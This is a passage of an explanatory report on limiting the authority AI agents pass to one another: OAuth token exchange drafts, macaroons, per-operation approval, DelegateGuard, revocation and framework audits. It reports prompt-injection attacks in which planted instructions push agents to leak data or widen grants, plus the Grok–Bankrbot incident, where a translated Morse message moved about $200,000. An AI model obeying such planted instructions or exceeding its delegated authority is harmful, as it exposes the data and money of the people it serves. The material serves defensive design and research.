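The standard includes a partial remedy, a field in the person's token called `may_act`, which names an agent allowed to act for that person. A server that enforces it would reject the report-writing agent. But the field is optional, and it doesn't help if the attacker controls an agent it names. A reply on the mailing list added that agents often don't know which helpers they need until they are doing the work, so nobody can list them all beforehand. Dana doesn't have this problem because her grant names a single caller.

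The write-up bases its case on the text of the standard rather than on an attack against a working system. It does cite a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Entra directory, where a service accepted actor tokens without checking which organisation they came from.

### Drafts for chains of agents

Several proposals from 2026 would record chains of agents more reliably. The first four described here are Internet-Drafts, which the IETF regards as work in progress. They expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

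*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft, would add a record to the token each time one agent passes authority to another. Each record names both agents and can include the limits that applied at that step. The authorization server must sign the record, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too, so that a compromised server couldn't invent a step by itself. The draft covers only linear chains and expires on 8 December 2026.

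*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes that the receiving service itself check every link in the delegation chain and reject the whole chain if any link adds a permission, loosens a condition or extends the expiry date. The proposal is a draft that expires on 6 March 2027.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the list of actors. Some of these disclose only part of the list. The draft expires on 17 December 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to name the acting agent in different kinds of token. That draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

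A related document describes how to carry identity and authorization from one organisation's OAuth system to another's. It is further along in the standards process, and the IETF (2026) asked for final comments by 11 May on making it a proposed standard.

A common format wouldn't settle how long a chain may be. Kale (2026) suggested on the same mailing list that the working group standardise chain length and the points at which an agent needs fresh authorization. Hassan's draft requires every service to set a maximum length but lets each choose its own.

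### Tokens that a holder can narrow

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the server whenever it wants a narrower token, but it can narrow a macaroon, a kind of token introduced in 2014, without contacting anyone. Hasbini (2026) explains in *Delegation Without Escalation* that each holder can add a caveat, which further restricts what the token allows, and that a chain of codes ties each caveat to all the earlier ones.

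Let k be a secret key that only Dana's endpoint knows, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the caveats. The codes are

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

HMAC combines a key with a text to produce a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Each code is the key for the next one. A macaroon contains its identifier, its caveats and only the last code.

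Suppose Dana's endpoint issues a grant that has two caveats, "invoice status only" and "expires in 30 days", and ends in the code s₂. The support agent holds this grant and wants a helper to ask about one customer. It uses s₂ as the key to add a third caveat, "customer 1187 only", and gives the helper the resulting grant, which ends in s₃ instead of s₂. The helper can't remove the new caveat because it would need s₂, which it can't calculate from s₃. When the helper calls, the endpoint recalculates all the codes from its secret key k, compares the last one with the helper's, and checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

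Any service that checks a macaroon this way needs k, and could therefore issue macaroons too. That would matter if several companies had to check the same token, but it doesn't while Dana's endpoint both issues and checks them.

An ordinary macaroon also works for anyone who has a copy. The support agent could give it to a contractor's agent and the endpoint would accept it, so Dana's rule against passing on the grant would have no effect. She could prevent this with a caveat that requires the caller to prove it holds a particular key. A draft published by the IETF builds this requirement into OAuth. To pass on a token, an agent signs a restricted version tied to the next agent's key. The service then checks the whole chain and the last agent's proof that it holds its key.

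The wider token remains valid after an agent makes a narrower one from it. The helper can ask only about customer 1187, but the support agent still has the token that covers every customer. Hassan concedes that his draft has this problem and doesn't solve it. The available mitigations are short lifetimes, tokens that only a named holder can use, and lists of withdrawn tokens.

### Permission for a single operation

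An agent that holds no reusable credential has nothing to pass on or lose. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, describe a protocol in which the agent never gains the ability to cause more than one operation per approval. Suppose a finance colleague wants the ledger agent to refund $50 to customer 1187:

1. The agent writes out the proposed operation in a fixed form, including the customer and the amount.
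2. A separate program called the custodian, which stores the ledger credential in encrypted form, supplies a fresh value so that nobody can reuse an old approval.
3. The colleague reviews the operation and signs a grant for that operation and that value. The grant also carries the key that unlocks the credential.
4. The custodian checks the grant, issues the refund and returns only the result to the agent.

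A planted instruction could make the agent propose a different refund, but the custodian wouldn't issue it without a matching signature from the colleague, so the protection depends on whether she reads what she signs.

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove that SUDP has six of them. An attacker who can read the custodian's memory while it works could still steal the credential, unless the custodian runs on hardware that protects its memory. They also compare SUDP with ten other designs, none of which fully ties an approval to one operation or fully limits how often someone can use it. They wrote the definitions themselves, so the comparison favours the protocol they built to meet them.

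Having a person approve each call suits refunds better than status lookups. Signing 20 approvals a day for one-word answers would be tedious for Dana's company, and Omar's agent may call at night. SUDP also lets a program with suitable authority sign, so Dana's endpoint could approve any call that meets her grant, but the approval would then be only as reliable as the endpoint's checks.

### What a passed-on grant may contain

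Suppose Dana changed her mind and let Omar's agent pass its grant on once. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give a rule for what the next agent may receive. If p is the parent grant and c the child grant made from it, software should create c only if

purpose(c) lies within purpose(p)

labels(c) ⊆ labels(p)

operations(c) ⊆ operations(p)

destinations(c) ⊆ destinations(p)

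depth(c) < depth(p)

Labels mark kinds of data, such as "invoice status", and the program that connects to the data source assigns them. Depth is the number of further times someone may pass the grant on. At the ledger, the rule would work like this:

| Term | Omar's agent | A child grant that passes | A child grant that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Billing questions | Billing questions by telephone | Market research |
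| Data labels | Invoice status | Invoice status | Invoice status and amount |
| Operations | Read | Read | Read and refund |
| Destinations | Support agent, customer | Support agent | An outside translation service |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any one entry in the last column would be enough for the software to refuse the child grant. It refuses when an agent tries to create the grant, before the helper starts work. Later, it checks each action against the helper's grant and checks that nobody has withdrawn that grant or any grant above it.

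Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this on five kinds of office work, such as summarising a contract or answering email. In 45 cases, they planted instructions to send data outside, create a wider grant or continue after a cancellation. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 cases respectively. The software blocked every attempt, but each attack broke one of the rules directly, so any correct implementation would have blocked it.

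In a more informative test with longer conversations, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in nine with it. The protected agents also completed all 45 ordinary tasks. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent was allowed to post comments that outsiders could read.

The paper proves that no check of this kind can prevent such leaks, because the check depends on who is acting, for what purpose, with which labels and towards which destination, but not on the content. It cannot distinguish an innocent comment from one containing a secret, so it must allow both or block both. In another test, a filter that searched messages for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks. Dana's status function avoids this trade-off because ordinary code fills in a one-word reply.

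In the same test, a plain list of permitted destinations did as well as DelegateGuard at stopping leaks, with three of 26 attacks succeeding against each. In ten other cases, an agent either acted after a cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them.

The rules can't correct a mistake in the original grant. When the researchers added one outside destination to it "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

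### Whether to forbid passing on

Some systems set tighter limits. Claude Managed Agents, for example, lets work pass down only one level. Anthropic's platform enforces this when a developer saves an agent. It rejects the list of agents that can receive work if the list includes another agent with its own settings for handing out work.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which an agent can create child agents only within its own tenant, the part of a shared system that belongs to one customer organisation. A child can't have more permissions than its parent or outlast it, and the design limits the number of generations. It would stop Omar's agent from creating a child at a contractor's company, though the two companies' agents could still call each other, but only under the intersection rule. The paper leaves performance tests for later.

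Alan Karp, who has worked on capabilities for decades, argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (2026) that such limits make systems less secure. He imagines someone who may query and update a database but has reached the maximum delegation depth. She wants to run a query with a program she doesn't fully trust. The sensible course is to give the program permission only to query, but the limit forbids that. So she gives it her own credential, which also lets it update the database in her name. The log then doesn't show which actions were hers and which were the program's. If she can't share the credential, she can still forward the program's requests as her own.

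DelegateGuard has this limitation. An agent whose remaining depth is zero can't create a child grant, however narrow. To choose a workable depth limit, the issuer must also know how other people organise their work. In another of Karp's examples, a limit of three works until one company adds a signing step without telling anyone, which breaks the service.

Karp would replace the block with a request, such as "Please do not delegate", and ask people who go against it why they did. The log would then show where the policy needs to change. His account of how people behave when a rule stops them from working is plausible, though it is based on years of consulting rather than measurements.

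Karp's argument is less convincing for agents. A model that has read a planted instruction may ignore a polite request, and its stated reason would be worthless. The argument is also strongest when the holder has broad authority to divide. Dana's grant covers one function with a one-word answer, so Omar's agent has little to gain by narrowing it for a helper.

Dana still can't prevent forwarding. If a contractor's agent asks Omar's agent for a status and Omar's agent passes the question along, her endpoint receives what looks like a normal call from support. Her other limits apply to that call too, so it is better not to depend on the ban alone. For a broader grant, she should probably allow narrower copies and require each recipient to have its own identity, so that the log shows who asked.

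### Withdrawing a grant

Expiry is the simplest way to end a grant because nobody has to remember to act, but it is easy to undermine. Hasbini describes access tokens that last an hour alongside refresh tokens that can be used to obtain new ones for 90 days, so the program effectively has access for 90 days. He recommends that no refresh extend a grant beyond its original end date.

Dana may need to end the grant sooner, perhaps because Omar's agent has started asking strange questions. With token exchange, cancelling the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a single event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. Some systems may pass on a cancellation, but the standard doesn't require it.

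Hasbini suggests using two remedies together. Tokens can expire quickly, so that a withdrawn one soon stops working, and the checking software can consult a list of withdrawals kept outside the chain. If cancellation instead has to pass from agent to agent, an attacker who controls one of them can keep everything below it running. Dana could keep her 30-day grant at the endpoint and have the authorization server issue tokens that last five minutes. If she deleted the grant, the endpoint would refuse the next call, but a more distant service that checked only the token would keep accepting it for up to five minutes.

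Withdrawing one caller's grant shouldn't cut off other callers. Suppose Dana lets both support and sales look up statuses, and both pass that access on to the same translation helper. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called VERA that treats each delegation as a link in a graph. VERA can revoke the link from Dana to support, and the helper keeps its access as long as another independent path remains valid, here the one through sales.

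The helper must then use that access only for sales. If the endpoint checked only whether the helper had some valid path, support could keep getting answers through the helper, so each call must identify the path it relies on. The endpoint should also not combine the two sets of permissions, since the total may exceed what either department was meant to have.

### Calls that are still running

A grant can end while the callee is working. Zhou and Zhang note that a helper may continue after the agent above it changes its plans, and that a queued message may go out after someone withdraws approval for it. Checking the grant only when a call arrives would miss both cases.

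DelegateGuard checks again at every action. In five of the ten cases that a plain list handled badly, the researchers cancelled a task and then had a helper try to send the finished work. The destination was still on the list, so only the software that checked for cancellation refused. Dana's enforcement point should confirm that the grant is still valid before each tool call and before the answer is sent.

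Stopping a refund halfway might do harm, unlike stopping a lookup. If the ledger agent has asked the bank to pay and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the money was sent, and trying again could pay the customer twice. For functions that change something, Dana has to decide in advance whether a call that has begun may finish. Under A2A, the callee could pause the task and ask for new authorization, if someone is available to give it.

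Existing sessions can also continue under old settings. In Claude Managed Agents, when a session starts, it copies the list of agents it may call. According to Anthropic, later changes to the list don't affect that session. A developer who removes the ledger agent from the list must therefore also stop any sessions already running. Withdrawing the grant also can't recover the statuses Omar's agent has already received.

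### A tool added after the grant

A grant that stays the same can come to allow more when something around it changes. Hasbini gives the example of a token that covers everything under the folder `/files/finance/`. If someone later moves legal files into a subfolder there, the token covers them too. Hassan's draft avoids this by comparing permission names character by character, with no patterns or prefixes.

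An agent can also gain permissions in a way their issuer never considered. Hasbini recounts that in May 2026 an attacker sent a membership token to the cryptocurrency wallet of Grok, xAI's agent, which let Grok make transfers through another agent, Bankrbot. The attacker then asked Grok to translate some Morse code. The translation was an instruction to send cryptocurrency to the attacker, and Bankrbot carried it out. The loss was about $200,000.

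Dana's grant doesn't cover later changes to her agent. If she connected a payroll tool, it would be outside the permitted tool set, and if she changed the status lookup, the agent's version number would no longer match the one in the grant.

Claude Managed Agents also fixes the version of each agent on a coordinator's list, which is called version pinning. If a developer leaves out the version number, Anthropic's platform chooses the latest version whenever someone saves the list. Without an explicit version number, a developer who resends the same list while changing something else could therefore accidentally give the coordinator Dana's new payroll tool.

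The caller's developer controls the pin, so if Dana removed a dangerous tool in version 4, callers pinned to version 3 would keep it until their developers updated their lists. In her own grant, the endpoint checks the version, so she can end access to the old version herself.

An agent's version number may not cover the tools it connects to, since whoever runs a tool server can change a tool without changing the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme called ETDI in which a provider signs each version of a tool's definition, including the permissions the tool needs. Dana's software could then refuse a definition that she hadn't approved.

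### What existing frameworks provide

*Delegation Without Trust* examines how much of this comes with the software developers already use. Its standard is that an agent fully controlled by an attacker still can't exceed the authority delegated to it. It derives eight requirements from this standard and checks three agent-building frameworks and MCP's July 2026 authorization rules against them.

For LangGraph, the researchers ran a real workflow with a script in place of the model and observed which tool calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP, they read the specification. They also read the specifications of several other standards, including token exchange and macaroons, to judge what those standards could contribute.

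| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP authorization | Token exchange | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Each delegation can only narrow | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Credentials tied to their holder | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Short-lived credentials | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | Partly | No | No |
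| Withdrawal that reaches the checks | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Complete audit record | No | No | Partly | No |
| Enforcement outside the model | No | Partly | No | Yes |

The three frameworks met none of the requirements by default, though none of them claims to be an authorization system and a developer can add the missing controls. Mellafe Zuvic likewise found that LangChain/LangGraph doesn't check the values in tool calls by default.

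MCP did better because it uses OAuth. For example, it ties each token to a named server, so a token for one server shouldn't work at another. The paper's ratings are rough, though. A separate table rates MCP lower on replacing keys and on withdrawal, and higher on audit records. Both tables show that MCP has no rule to make each delegation narrower than the last.

The researchers also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that is narrower than the old one and usable only by the receiving agent. It also checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised helper could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

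These are the researchers' tests of their own unreleased program, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. The broker failed one test, which they included to show its limits. In that test, an attacker who could pass as the rightful holder used a stolen token. The broker would presumably also allow a harmful request within the token's terms, such as a planted question about a customer Omar's agent was allowed to ask about.
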